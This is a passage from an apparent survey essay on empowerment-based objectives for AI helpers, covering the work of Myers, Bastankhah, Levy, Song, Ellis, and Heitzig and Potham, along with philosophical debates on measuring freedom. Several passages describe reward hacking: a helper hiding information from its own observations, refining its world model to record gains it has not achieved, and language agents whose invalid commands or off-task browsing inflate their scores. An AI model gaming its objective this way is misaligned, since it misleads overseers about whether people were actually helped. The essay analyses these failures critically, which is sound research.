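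Suppose a person in a bedroom with one door heads for the kitchen half the time and otherwise stays put. The kitchen makes up a tenth of all later situations in the data. When the person heads for the kitchen, they are certain to get there, so the first score, which takes the action into account, is log2(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. Without knowledge of the action, the probability of the kitchen is one half, so the second score is log2(0.5/0.1), or 2.32 bits. The reward is the difference, 1 bit. If a box blocks the door, the person stays in the bedroom whatever they try, so the two scores are equal and the reward is zero. The helper therefore learns to move the box without being told about doors.

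The reward, averaged over what the person does and what follows, is the mutual information between the person's actions and later situations. This is effective empowerment because the average is over the person's actual behavior. The helper uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to increase its total reward over time. Myers and colleagues also prove a link between this total and the reward the person can expect, assuming the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states.

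### Crowded grids and a shared kitchen

Myers and colleagues first tested their new helper on the grid of Du and colleagues, in which blocks stand between a simulated person and a goal. The original has two blocks, and they added versions with five, seven and ten. With two blocks, the new helper eventually did about as well as the older empowerment helper but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it earned much higher rewards than the older helper, which did worse than one that moved at random.

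The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkwardly laid-out kitchen. The networks received images. A model trained to imitate human players stood in for the person, and the helper moved ingredients and dishes. The table shows the average score in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Learned embedding | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
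| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The random helper is the most informative comparison because it beat reward inference in two of the three kitchens and the older method in all of them. The helper using the learned embedding scored 21% to 40% higher than the random one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, this helper learned to wait until the person put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. It did this because its reward depends on how much the person's actions change what happens.

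These results show that the method can help where nobody has written down the relevant variables, but not how much of the gain comes from the embedding. The older method uses the variance of final positions and looks only a short way ahead, so the two helpers differ in their measure and planning as well as their state description. Planning clearly matters, since Myers and colleagues' own helper did far worse when they made it choose the most empowering action at each step without regard to later rewards. Leaving the helper's action out of the networks also hurt performance, especially with many blocks. They didn't test the method with real people.

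### What the embedding treats as distinct

Training compares situations by what came before them. If two later situations provide the same evidence about every earlier situation and action, ψ can give them the same numbers without any loss. For example, two random patterns of raindrops on a window provide no evidence about what the person did an hour ago, so the embedding can merge them. If the person's actions make one situation more likely relative to the other, a perfectly trained ψ gives them different numbers.

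A perfectly trained embedding would therefore preserve all the information about the person's actions that the raw record contains. If the record is a camera image and the person flips the lamp switches at random, all 256 patterns remain distinct. The calls are still missing because the camera never recorded them. In this ideal case, the designer chooses the description by choosing the record, and the network only compresses that record.

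In practice, networks have limited size and limited data, so they lose more differences than they would under perfect training. They are more likely to keep a difference if it helps them pick out true pairs. For example, they are likely to keep the time on a kitchen clock because the current time predicts the later time. The clock takes up room in the embedding but adds nothing to the reward, since φ and φ′ predict it equally well. Networks more easily lose a difference that seldom helps, even if the person controls it completely.

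Suppose a person leaves by an emergency exit once in a thousand departures and by the front door the rest of the time. If the two exits lead to different places, full empowerment counts the choice between them as 1 bit, while effective empowerment counts it as 0.011 bits. A lamp that the person switches on every other evening is worth 1 bit of effective empowerment, almost ninety times as much. If the helper needs somewhere to store boxes, putting them in front of the emergency exit would therefore reduce effective empowerment very little.

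Training can lose even those 0.011 bits. If the network trains on batches of 256 departures, more than three-quarters of the batches would contain no use of the exit. Merging the two exits reduces the network's ability to match pasts with futures by at most 0.011 bits per departure, so it would do better to use its capacity to represent the lamp. If nobody uses the exit while the helper is learning, the data contain nothing that distinguishes it from a wall.

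More data about emergencies would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the record shows when there is a fire, and the person always takes the exit during a fire. The action is then completely predictable from the situation, so it adds no information and effective empowerment at that moment is zero. The exit can still count indirectly, because the helper adds up empowerment over time and a person who escapes has choices later. To learn this, the helper has to experience fires in training, including some in which the exit was blocked.

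The same property gives the helper a way to cheat. Suppose a person turns left out of the house on weekdays and right on weekends. If the helper's record includes the day of the week, the turn is predictable and counts for zero bits. If the helper covers the calendar, the turn looks like a chance event with odds of five to two and counts for 0.86 bits, although the person's options haven't changed. Myers and colleagues assume that the person and the helper share one state space, so both have the same record of the situation. They warn that a helper able to restrict the information in its own observations could engage in reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Covering the calendar would be one example. A designer can guard against this by fixing the record and keeping it out of the helper's control, but someone again has to decide what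 the record includes.

The method also requires the helper to observe the person's actions, which may be hard in a real home. The helper learns by trial and error with the person, so it can discover the value of an exit only after the person has needed it.

### Features that control can ignore

A network can also learn its description of outcomes through training to maximize empowerment. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), Mahsa Bastankhah and colleagues study a lone agent that learns a set of skills, each a different way of behaving. A second network, the discriminator, predicts which skill the agent used from the starting situation and the outcome. The agent maximizes empowerment by learning skills that are easy to tell apart by their results.

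The discriminator contains two embeddings. The forward embedding groups starting situations that offer the same possibilities, and the backward embedding groups outcomes that the agent reaches in the same ways. The analysis assumes that both are minimal, meaning that two situations have the same embedding whenever telling them apart would not help identify which skill the agent used.

Bastankhah and colleagues divide the features of the world into three groups. For a person in a wheelchair, the chair's position is controllable. Ice on the path is outside the person's control but affects where the chair can go. The shape of the clouds is outside the person's control and affects nothing else. They call features like the clouds control-irrelevant.

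Their main theorem shows that an agent can always reach maximum empowerment with skills that ignore control-irrelevant features. An uncontrollable feature of the outcome carries no information about which skill produced that outcome, so it adds nothing to the score. And any skill that reacts to the clouds has a counterpart that ignores them and produces the same distribution of controllable outcomes. Some equally good skills may still react to the clouds, so the paper assumes that, among equally good skills, the agent chooses those whose actions depend least on the situation. Under this assumption, both embeddings ignore the clouds.

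The result doesn't apply to uncontrollable features that change what the agent can do, such as the ice, so these can stay in the embedding. The paper also proves that in some worlds the two embeddings together miss a feature that matters for control. It shows that the backward embedding misses no such feature if the controllable part of the world is deterministic and, for any two outcomes, there is a starting point from which the agent can reach both within the horizon.

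A reliable panel of eight lamps meets these conditions with a horizon of only four steps, because for any two patterns, some pattern is within four switches of both. All 256 patterns therefore get different numbers. The embedding discards the clouds, which already added nothing under the formula, and keeps the lamp panel. So the theorem supports learned descriptions as a way to remove noise, but it gives a helper no reason to prefer the phone to the lamps.

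One of the paper's examples also shows how an outcome embedding can be too narrow for a helper. An agent walks up to a door that is open half the time, whatever the agent does. The backward embedding maps arriving at the open door and arriving at the locked door to the same outcome, because both follow from the same behavior. The forward embedding separates them, since the open door leads to more places. A helper that used only the backward embedding would be indifferent between leaving the person at an open door and leaving them at a locked one. Many existing methods use a single embedding as both the forward and the backward embedding. When Bastankhah and colleagues forced the two to match in a small test world, measured empowerment fell from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to zero.

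The larger experiments added random noise to the observations of a simulated maze, a four-legged robot and a kitchen shown as images. The embeddings varied roughly a thousand times more with the real features than with the noise. In the maze, a linear formula recovered the agent's coordinates from the embedding almost perfectly. Agents that later learned tasks from the frozen embeddings did much better than agents that learned from the noisy observations. However, the noise had no effect on anything else in these worlds, which makes it easier to discard than most of what a home camera records. The theorem also covers only agents that observe the whole situation, and none of the experiments involved an agent helping a person.

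### A limit on what an encoder can yield

How an agent describes its starting situation also limits what it can achieve. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) proved an upper bound of this kind in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*. Their agent uses an encoder, a network that turns each observation into a shorter code, and chooses its actions based on that code.

The bound implies that, on average, no such encoder yields more empowerment than one that keeps a sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is a summary containing everything in the observation that helps predict the next observation after a given action.

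For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to be on cell 2 or cell 4 of a corridor and can step one cell left or right. If its code distinguishes the two cells, it can choose between two known outcomes from either one, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the code merges them, a step left ends on cell 1 or 3 and a step right ends on cell 3 or 5. Half the time the agent ends on cell 3, which either step is equally likely to have led to, so empowerment falls to 0.5 bits.

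The proof generalizes this case. A merged code makes the agent act through a blend of two channels, and a blend never carries more information than its channels do on average. Merging also causes a second loss by forcing the agent to use the same skills in both places, even if different skills would suit each one.

Levy and colleagues then trained encoders to maximize empowerment. In a room that the agent observed as a 32-by-32 grayscale image, the trained encoder supported about 8.2 bits of distinguishable skills, or around 300 skills. A random, untrained encoder supported about 3.5 bits, or 11 skills. The trained encoder also helped when the raw observation was small. When the agent received its coordinates along with two random numbers, it reached 11 bits with the encoder and 6.6 bits without. In theory, the raw observation can't do worse than any encoder, because it is a sufficient statistic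 of itself. The gap shows that the agents learned more easily from the shorter code.

The bound concerns the situations an agent can tell apart before acting. It doesn't cover how to describe outcomes, which remain raw observations in this work. For a helper, this suggests a way to be useful while leaving the world almost unchanged. For example, labeling identical switches would let a person choose which lamp to light instead of guessing. But the bound applies equally to the lamp switches and the buttons on the phone. It gives a reason to keep starting situations separate when they call for different actions, but it can't be used to decide which results of those actions matter.

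### Text as a situation

Text makes it harder to decide when two situations are the same. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used their method, EELMA, to measure how much influence language models have when they act through text, for instance by browsing websites. They wanted a measure of general ability that doesn't require someone to write tasks and scoring rules.

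A counting method would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different situations. EELMA instead fine-tunes a pretrained text-embedding language model using a small set of extra weights. Another network reduces each observation and action to 32 numbers. The rest closely follows the method of Myers and colleagues. One score includes the agent's action, another leaves it out, and the average difference between them estimates effective empowerment. Finite training can leave an error in this estimate that varies with the situation and the action, so some estimates are negative, although true mutual information never is.

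Song and colleagues tested the method on two games whose true answer they could calculate, a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle with disks on three rods). A language model reworded the descriptions of each position in many ways. With these reworded descriptions, EELMA's typical error was 0.048 bits on the grid and 0.127 bits on the puzzle, compared with 0.302 and 0.438 bits for direct counting. This is good evidence that a learned embedding can merge different wordings of the same situation, which no simple rule about strings could do.

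On realistic websites, empowerment rose with performance in three of the four task groups, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 (1 means the same order). The fourth group, shopping, showed no clear relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was 0.39, higher than for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited.

The exceptions show what counts as an outcome under the embedding. In tasks on a copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for outside pages in about 40% of its attempts. These pages raised its empowerment score but had nothing to do with the tasks. In a simulated retail help desk, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented invalid commands. Each kind of invalid command produced its own error message, so these commands reliably affected later text.

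Like the lamp patterns, the error messages are distinct and respond to what the agent does, but they are useless. A helper using this measure to assist a person at a keyboard could raise the score by giving the person access to many different errors. Song and colleagues recognize this limitation and compare it to salary negotiations, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

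### When one word reverses the meaning

Rewording tests whether an embedding merges differently worded texts that have the same meaning. A person also needs the embedding to separate similarly worded texts that have different meanings, such as "transfer the money" and "do not transfer the money", which differ by two words but lead to very different outcomes.

General-purpose text embeddings have trouble with such pairs. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the models learning a word's meaning from the words around it, since opposites tend to appear in similar contexts. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embeddings fail even a simple negation example. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that captions and their negated versions overlap in CLIP, a widely used network trained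 on images and their captions. But a text-only sentence encoder in the same comparison kept them clearly apart.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that the vision-language embeddings it examines do encode negation. Adding "not" shifts an embedding by about 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The failure to handle negation comes from how similarity scores use this information. This matters for empowerment because contrastive training doesn't have to rely on the original similarities and can learn to magnify a small difference in wording if different futures follow.

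Experiments with EELMA give some evidence that this works. On the grid, the estimates closely tracked the true values, even though a single digit can be all that distinguishes two positions. In another experiment, agents had to find a password and log in to an administration page. A valid password gives access to many more pages than an invalid one, though the two may look alike as text. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, compared with −0.112 for an invalid one.

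These differences appeared often in the data and had immediate consequences. But a person may write "do not resuscitate" on a medical form once in a lifetime, and the consequence may come twenty years later. Contrastive training on that person's records would provide almost no information about the difference, so the outcome would depend on how the original text embedding represented the word "not". The emergency exit has the same problem, but here the whole option depends on one short word.

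### Predictable text as the absence of choice

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis and colleagues, describes the coding assistant that stops when the text becomes hard to predict. The situation is the program text so far, the person's action is the next piece of text, and the outcome is the text that follows. The method uses this text directly, without an embedding to determine which programs count as the same.

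The justification starts with effective empowerment, which is the information that the person's next piece of text carries about the later text. This can't exceed the uncertainty about the next piece itself. If a language model can predict what the person will type, the typing carries little information, so the assistant may as well do it. The method estimates the uncertainty from a single example:

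surprise = −log2 (probability that the language model gives to the text the person wrote)

The threshold, η, limits the total surprise of the continuation that the assistant learns to write. In the tests with simulated programmers, η was 0.32, so the model had to give the whole continuation a probability above 80%. Suppose that the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. The first three together have a probability of 92%, but all four have a probability of 55%, so the assistant learns to write only the first three.

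Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on a language model's solutions to 4,138 programming problems. The same model played the programmer in the main tests, on 554 problems. With one assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the best alternative. The alternatives included assistants trained to write a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), so the advantage doesn't come simply from shorter suggestions.

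Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One used the empowerment rule, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens at a time. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. Its suggestions were also about half as long and came less often, at around 208 per person instead of 333, so the study can't show whether its advantage came from choosing better stopping points or from interrupting less. More people (61%) also found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

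The rule's result depends on what the language model has access to. Ellis and colleagues deliberately withheld the problem statement from the model that estimated surprise. If the model had read the problem, it could have predicted more of the program, and by the same rule the person would have had fewer choices to make, even though they would have been just as free to write a different program. As in the covered calendar example, the amount of choice depends on what the description of the starting situation includes.

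The rule also measures how surprising a word is, not how much depends on it. Suppose a person writes a line that gives access to users who are *not* banned, and the model had given the word "not" a probability of 10%, which is a surprise of 3.3 bits. At the strict threshold of 0.32, the assistant learns to stop before the word. But the study with real people used a threshold of 4, which allows the total probability of a suggestion to fall to about 6%. If the surrounding text is predictable enough, the assistant learns to include the "not" in its suggestion, and with it the decision about who gets access.

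Now suppose the person has to name a variable and 32 names are equally likely. The surprise is 5 bits, so the assistant stops and leaves the name to the person, even though the program would do the same thing with any of them. Changing the threshold can't correct this, because it would move the stopping point for both choices together. To rank the "not" as more important than the name, the assistant would need some account of what the program is for, or at least a list of things people might want it to do.

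## Outcomes listed openly as possible goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham begin with a list of goals that people might have. They treat power as the capability to attain many different goals, an idea they take from the capability approach in welfare economics. The listed goals form a goal set, which is part of the helper's world model (its account of the possible states of the world and how actions lead from one to another).

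People can read a goal set, unlike an embedding, so someone who notices that it contains no phone calls can add them. Heitzig and Potham don't supply a list, but they expect designers to derive one from the representations inside large language models, using statistics about human goals in general instead of data about one person. People could inspect such a list only if the designers also wrote it out in words.

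### A goal as a set of states

A goal is the set of all states in which the person would have what they want. "The house is lit" is the set of states with at least one lamp on, wherever the person is standing. It includes 255 of the 256 lamp patterns, and "the house is dark" includes the remaining one. A goal can therefore group together lamp patterns that the world model distinguishes for other purposes.

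A goal can't depend on a distinction that the world model lacks. If the states don't record phone calls, nobody can write down a goal about phone calls. The same applies to past events. The goal of eating an apple after finishing the coffee, an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, can be written as a set of states only if each state records what happened before it.

Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, a condition they call coverage. Coverage guarantees that a person's power never falls below zero, but they acknowledge that it is a weak requirement. In the house with the locked door, the broken lamp panel and the dead phone, a goal set that lists only the eight places meets it, because the person is always in one of them. A set with a single goal that contains every state also meets it.

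### From capability to bits

The first step is to measure how well the person could attain one particular goal, g, from the current state, s. Heitzig and Potham call this the capability, C:

- C(s, g) = 1 if s is already in g.
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is outside g and nothing further can happen.
- C(s, g) = γ × (the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities) in all other cases.

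The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant goals count for less. Suppose it is 0.9 and the garden is two steps away. If the way is always clear, the person's capability to be in the garden is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If there is a 50% chance that the garden door jams permanently, the capability is 0.405. The probability of reaching a goal depends on the helper's behavior and on a model of how the person would act if they had that goal. The model can allow for the person's mistakes.

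Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of C from six axioms. More than one formula satisfies these axioms, so Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest, which they call a pragmatic choice.

The second step combines the capabilities for all the goals into individual power, I:

I(s) = log2 ( sum over all goals g of C(s, g)^ζ )

The exponent ζ gives extra weight to goals that the person can attain reliably. It must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses that have four different outcomes in total. Both have 1 bit of empowerment, but if each outcome is a goal and ζ is 2, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first person and 4 × ¼ = 1 for the second.

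When the goals are certain and the discount is negligible, this equals log2 of the number of goals the person can attain. The table gives its values for the house, where the person can reach four places at the start and the lamps are stuck off.

| Goal set | Unlock the door | Fix the lamp panel | Fix the phone | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 places | +1 bit | 0 | 0 | Door |
| 8 places, calls to 15 contacts, house lit, house dark | +0.85 bits | +0.26 bits | +2 bits | Phone |
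| 8 places, calls to 15 contacts, 256 lamp patterns | +0.85 bits | +5.70 bits | +2 bits | Panel |

All three goal sets satisfy coverage. The second keeps the lamps in the world model and still leads to the repair most people would want. But this improvement comes from someone's decision to give lighting two goals and calling fifteen.

The gains no longer add up as they did under empowerment, because these sets list places, calls and lighting separately. For the bits from independent parts of life to add up, the set has to list every combination, such as "in the kitchen, with the house lit, talking to the doctor". Heitzig and Potham assume such combined goals in the axiom that gives the formula its logarithm.

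### How the measure relates to channel capacity

Heitzig and Potham compare their measure, individual power, with empowerment in a world where a single choice leads to a final state. They prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment if each final state is a goal of its own, ζ is 1, and the person always picks the best action for their goal.

If a lamp does the opposite of its switch setting one time in ten, the person can attain either "on" or "off" with probability 0.9. Individual power is therefore log2 1.8, or 0.85 bits, compared with 0.53 bits of empowerment. If the switch always works, both measures give 1 bit. Individual power can be lower than empowerment for people who make mistakes. A person who sets the unreliable switch at random, whatever they want, has a capability of 0.5 for each goal. Individual power is then zero, while empowerment is still 0.53 bits because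 it describes the best possible use of the switch.

In a world without chance or mistakes, this goal set makes the two measures equal, and both count final states. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the theory, suggested dividing the final states into blocks and making each block a goal. Such a goal set has the same effect as a state description, since two final states in the same block count as one outcome.

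The 2026 version allows goals to overlap, so a person can be counted as having power without having any choice. Suppose a goal set lists "in the garden", "outdoors", "near the roses" and "away from the kitchen". A person beside the roses who cannot move or do anything else satisfies all four goals and so has 2 bits of power. Dividing the states into non-overlapping blocks avoids this.

When every outcome is a goal, chance also makes empowerment and individual power rank states differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state, a perfectly rational person chose among eight actions that led to five outcomes with varying probabilities. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by a quantity that increases with individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so a helper maximizing one measure would often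 choose a different state than a helper maximizing the other.

A measure based on goals can also detect a fault that empowerment misses. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an interface gives the person whichever of two results they want 90% of the time. If someone swaps the connections and the person keeps using the interface as before, each request produces the wrong result or none, so the person's capability to get each result falls from 0.9 to zero. Empowerment stays the same because the same set of actions can still produce the same results. A helper that maximizes empowerment therefore has no reason to repair the connections, while one that maximizes individual power does.

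### Every listed goal counts alike

Under the axiom that Heitzig and Potham call neutrality, individual power depends only on how many goals the person can attain at each level of capability, not on which goals they are. If a person loses the ability to call a doctor and gains an equal ability to light the third lamp, their power is unchanged, provided both goals are in the set of possible goals.

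Neutrality prevents a designer from giving favorite goals extra weight in the formula. But a goal outside the set has no weight, so the designer's opinion still affects which goals count. Heitzig and Potham mention that a helper could instead weight each goal by a learned estimate of how likely it is, but their main proposal keeps the weights equal.

Under two more of their axioms, adding a goal that the person can't attain leaves power unchanged, and any increase in the capability for a goal raises power. Adding an attainable goal to the list therefore always raises power, even if it differs from an existing goal only by a flower bed.

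Suppose a person can be sure of attaining any one of four goals: walk in the garden, cook a meal, read in the study, or call a friend. This gives log2 4, or 2 bits, of power. If someone replaces "walk in the garden" with five separately attainable walks, one for each of the garden's paths, the set has eight goals and power rises to 3 bits. Gaining a new fifth goal instead, such as playing the piano, would raise power only to log2 5, or 2.32 bits, so rewriting one entry adds about three times as much power as gaining a new ability.

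The rewriting also changes what the helper protects, even though the person's life stays the same. With four goals, a stuck garden gate and a dead phone each reduce the person's empowerment by 0.42 bits. With eight, the gate reduces it by 1.42 bits and the phone by only 0.19, so the helper would give up the phone to keep the gate working.

When a helper serves several people, splitting a goal can also work against the person whose goal it is. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that favors those who have least. If the parameter for inequality aversion is 1 (their choice in 2025) and all the goals are certain, the helper tries to make this sum small:

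1 / (number of goals the first person can attain) + 1 / (number the second can attain) + …

Suppose two neighbors lead identical lives, but the set lists four goals for the first and eight for the second because it splits the second neighbor's walk into several goals. The helper can make one new goal attainable for one of them. Helping the first neighbor reduces the sum to 1/5 + 1/8 = 0.325, while helping the second reduces it to 1/4 + 1/9 = 0.361. The helper therefore chooses the first, although it would have been indifferent if the set had listed the walk once for each neighbor.

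Heitzig and Potham warn in an appendix that a separate goal set can distort the measure through error or manipulation, because some goals are "individuated in much more variations than others" and some are much broader. Error is likely even when designers are honest, since a keen gardener may list a dozen things to do in a garden and only one to do in a kitchen.

### How many options, but not which ones

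The model of human mistakes puts some limit on the number of options. Suppose the helper offers a menu of k actions, each of which attains a different goal. The person tends to pick the right one but is more likely to go wrong on a long menu. Heitzig and Potham assume this probability of picking correctly:

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses. A longer menu adds goals to the sum but lowers the capability for each. They show that individual power is highest at about

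k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

The table shows the result for β = 2 and ζ = 2, counting only the goals on the menu.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

A helper that maximizes empowerment would offer all twenty options, while this one offers six. Even with six, the person picks the wrong option 40% of the time. When ζ is 2, more reliable people also succeed only a little more than half the time at the best menu size, because the helper offers them more options. A larger ζ would favor shorter menus and fewer mistakes.

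Because of neutrality, the score doesn't depend on which six options appear. If the goal set lists six kinds of tea separately, a menu of six teas scores 1.09 bits, the same as a menu that offers a doctor, a friend, a meal, a bath, a walk and a book. The formula also treats every mistake as a complete failure, so getting green tea instead of black counts the same as getting a bath instead of a doctor.

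The limit also doesn't reliably keep a helper away from the lamp panel. A single menu of 256 patterns would overwhelm the person, but a panel with eight switches lets them make eight easy choices instead. If they set each switch as intended nine times in ten, they get the whole pattern right 43% of the time. With ζ at 2 and every pattern listed as a goal, the sum is 256 × 0.43², or about 47, and its base-2 logarithm is about 5.6 bits.

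### Making every state a goal

In the same appendix, Heitzig and Potham propose a way to avoid a separate list: make every state in the world model a goal. This works most simply when the possible futures form a tree, so that each state has only one history. If the person's behavior also divides into steps, each aimed at the next state on the way to the goal, the sum over goals becomes a recursion:

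2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × ( sum over next states s′ of p(s, s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′) )

Here p(s, s′) is the probability that the person gets to s′ next when they try to. The 1 counts the current state, which the person has already reached. Each possible next state contributes everything the person can reach from there, reduced by the discount and by any chance of not getting there. Nobody has to list the goals, and the calculation is shorter because the helper no longer goes through them one at a time.

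If nothing depends on chance, the person makes no mistakes and the discount is negligible, 2^I(s) is the number of states from the current one onward. Suppose a person in the hall can go to the garden, the kitchen or the study, or call a friend, and the evening ends there. The count is 1 + 4 = 5, so I(s) is 2.32 bits. Now suppose the world model also records which of five garden paths the person takes next. The garden then counts for 1 + 5 = 6 states, and the total from the hall is 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, or 3.32 bits. The more detailed world model has added back the extra bit. If the model includes the paths, a stuck garden gate lowers I(s) by 1.32 bits and a dead phone lowers it by 0.15. Without the paths, each lowers it by 0.32 bits.

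The recursion also repeats the failure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found in empowerment, in their example with seven useless toggles, four real goals and three steps. When futures don't form a tree, the recursion counts every possible continuation as a goal, including unfinished ones. Freeing the toggles gives 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 continuations, or 9.2 bits. Opening the way to the four goals gives 16, or 4 bits, if reaching a goal ends the episode. So for a person who makes no mistakes, the robot again frees the toggles and leaves every real goal out of reach. A hand-written list of the four goals would have prevented this.

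Heitzig and Potham considered a similar idea in 2025 and rejected it. They wrote that goals consisting of single final states seemed too specific, and that the resulting goal set "would not behave well under world model refinements". Splitting the garden into five paths is such a refinement. The 2026 appendix removes the independent list but doesn't explain how to prevent this effect.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 simulation shows the approach working where the choice of states is easy. In a small grid, a locked door separates a person from a goal cell, and the robot doesn't know which cell that is. The set of possible goals contains every open cell. The robot first learns how the person would act for each possible goal, then learns its own behavior while estimating the person's power from randomly sampled goals. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step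 out of the way. This is evidence that a robot can learn to help from a broad list of goals without knowing the person's actual goal, but it is weak evidence about the list itself, because the person wanted to reach a cell and every open cell was on the list. Heitzig and Potham were also unsure whether the second stage of learning would converge in general, and in 2026 they left estimation in large worlds to a companion paper.

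An advantage of taking the goals from a world model is that its builders can test whether it predicts events correctly without relying on anyone's view of a good life. But two accurate models can differ in their level of detail. In a room with eight lamps, a model that predicts the electricity bill has to track only how many are on, which gives nine lighting states, while one that predicts which corner is bright enough to read in has to track which lamps are on, which gives 256.

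Heitzig and Potham list this decision among the possible faults they want independent critics to examine. In their conclusion, they say that the training of the world model, its granularity and the choice of possible goals could each produce a "convenient" but inaccurate picture and lead to wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximizing this kind of objective can exploit the choice of its own goal set, a failure they take up in a separate manuscript. A helper that makes every state a goal and also learns its own world model could easily do this by modeling the garden in more detail, recording a gain in the person's power without opening any gates. Designers can take the world model out of the helper's control, but then they have to decide how many states a garden has.

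## The objection that options cannot be counted without being valued

Counting a garden's states is like measuring freedom, a problem that philosophers and economists have debated for decades. People often say that one country is freer than another, or that a new law leaves everyone less free. To support such a claim with a total, we have to decide where one possible action ends and the next begins, and whether some actions deserve more weight than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* treats these as the central problems in measuring overall freedom. The objection to any neutral total is that nobody can solve them without judging which actions matter. Some liberals, including Ronald Dworkin and, in later work, John Rawls, avoid the total by treating a call for more freedom as shorthand for a list of particular liberties, chosen for the sake of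 other values.

### Traffic lights and religion

In his essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. Britain allowed religion but presumably had far more traffic lights per head. Taylor imagined an apologist for Albania arguing that its people were freer, because traffic lights restrict more acts than a ban on worship does. Few Londoners worshipped in public, and most who did went once a week, while nearly everyone had to stop at traffic lights every day. A Londoner who met five red lights a day, for example, would be stopped 1,825 times a year, while a ban on worship would stop a weekly worshipper 52 times.

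Taylor thought this conclusion absurd because religion, unlike a minute at a junction, is central to how many people understand their lives. He concluded that judgments about freedom depend on people's purposes and how significant those purposes are.

The example refutes a simple count of obstructed acts, but a more careful count can avoid the problem. A red light delays a driver but removes little that the driver could do that day, and it may help people get around by preventing collisions. A ban on religion rules out religious schools, festivals, books and funerals, along with every plan of life that includes them. Albania's government forbade much else, including most foreign travel. A defender of counting can therefore agree that Britain was freer. Taylor's supporters can reply that people would trust the careful count only as long as it matched their sense of what matters.

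### A theorem that leads to counting

Economists approached the problem by asking which rules a ranking of freedom should obey. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, compared menus, meaning sets of options from which a person picks one. They proposed three axioms:

- **No choice:** any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- **Some choice:** a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
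- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change how they compare.

They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it ranks menus by the number of options. For example, {tea, walk} and {bath, book} must rank equally. Tea alone and a bath alone offer equal freedom, so by independence {tea, walk} ranks equally with {bath, walk}. A walk alone and a book alone also offer equal freedom, so {bath, walk} ranks equally with {bath, book}. The same steps work for any two menus of the same size. The second axiom, extended by independence, then puts larger menus above smaller ones.

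In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of a count, so it ranks situations in the same way. But the theorem does not by itself justify a helper that counts outcomes, because it takes the list of options as given and treats two entries as different simply because someone listed them separately. If the list contains 256 lamp patterns, the count is 256, but the theorem gives no reason to list them that way.

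Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tested which axiom matters most by weakening the others, so that an extra option may leave freedom unchanged and independence applies only when options are added. The remaining rankings still count options, though they may count only up to some ceiling. The no-choice axiom is therefore the main source of the result. It treats a menu containing only a good job and a menu containing only a terrible one as equal. Foster interprets the theorem as describing what is left to measure when nobody knows the quality of the options. If the person's preferences are known, supporters of the axiom have to explain why a measure should ignore those preferences.

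Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting rule naive. A choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one, although both menus have two options. This intuition conflicts with independence. A blue car alone and a train alone offer equal freedom under the first axiom, so by independence adding a red car to each must leave them equal, but the red car intuitively adds more freedom to the train than to the blue car.

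### Bad options

Amartya Sen, the economist who developed the capability approach, objected to counting options without regard to their quality. He thought it odd to say that three options a person regards as bad, awful and gruesome give as much freedom as three they regard as good, terrific and wonderful. He also considered someone who can have a car and then gains the option of a similar one with a defective gearbox. The person can't do any better than before, so Sen thought it reasonable to say that their opportunities haven't really grown.

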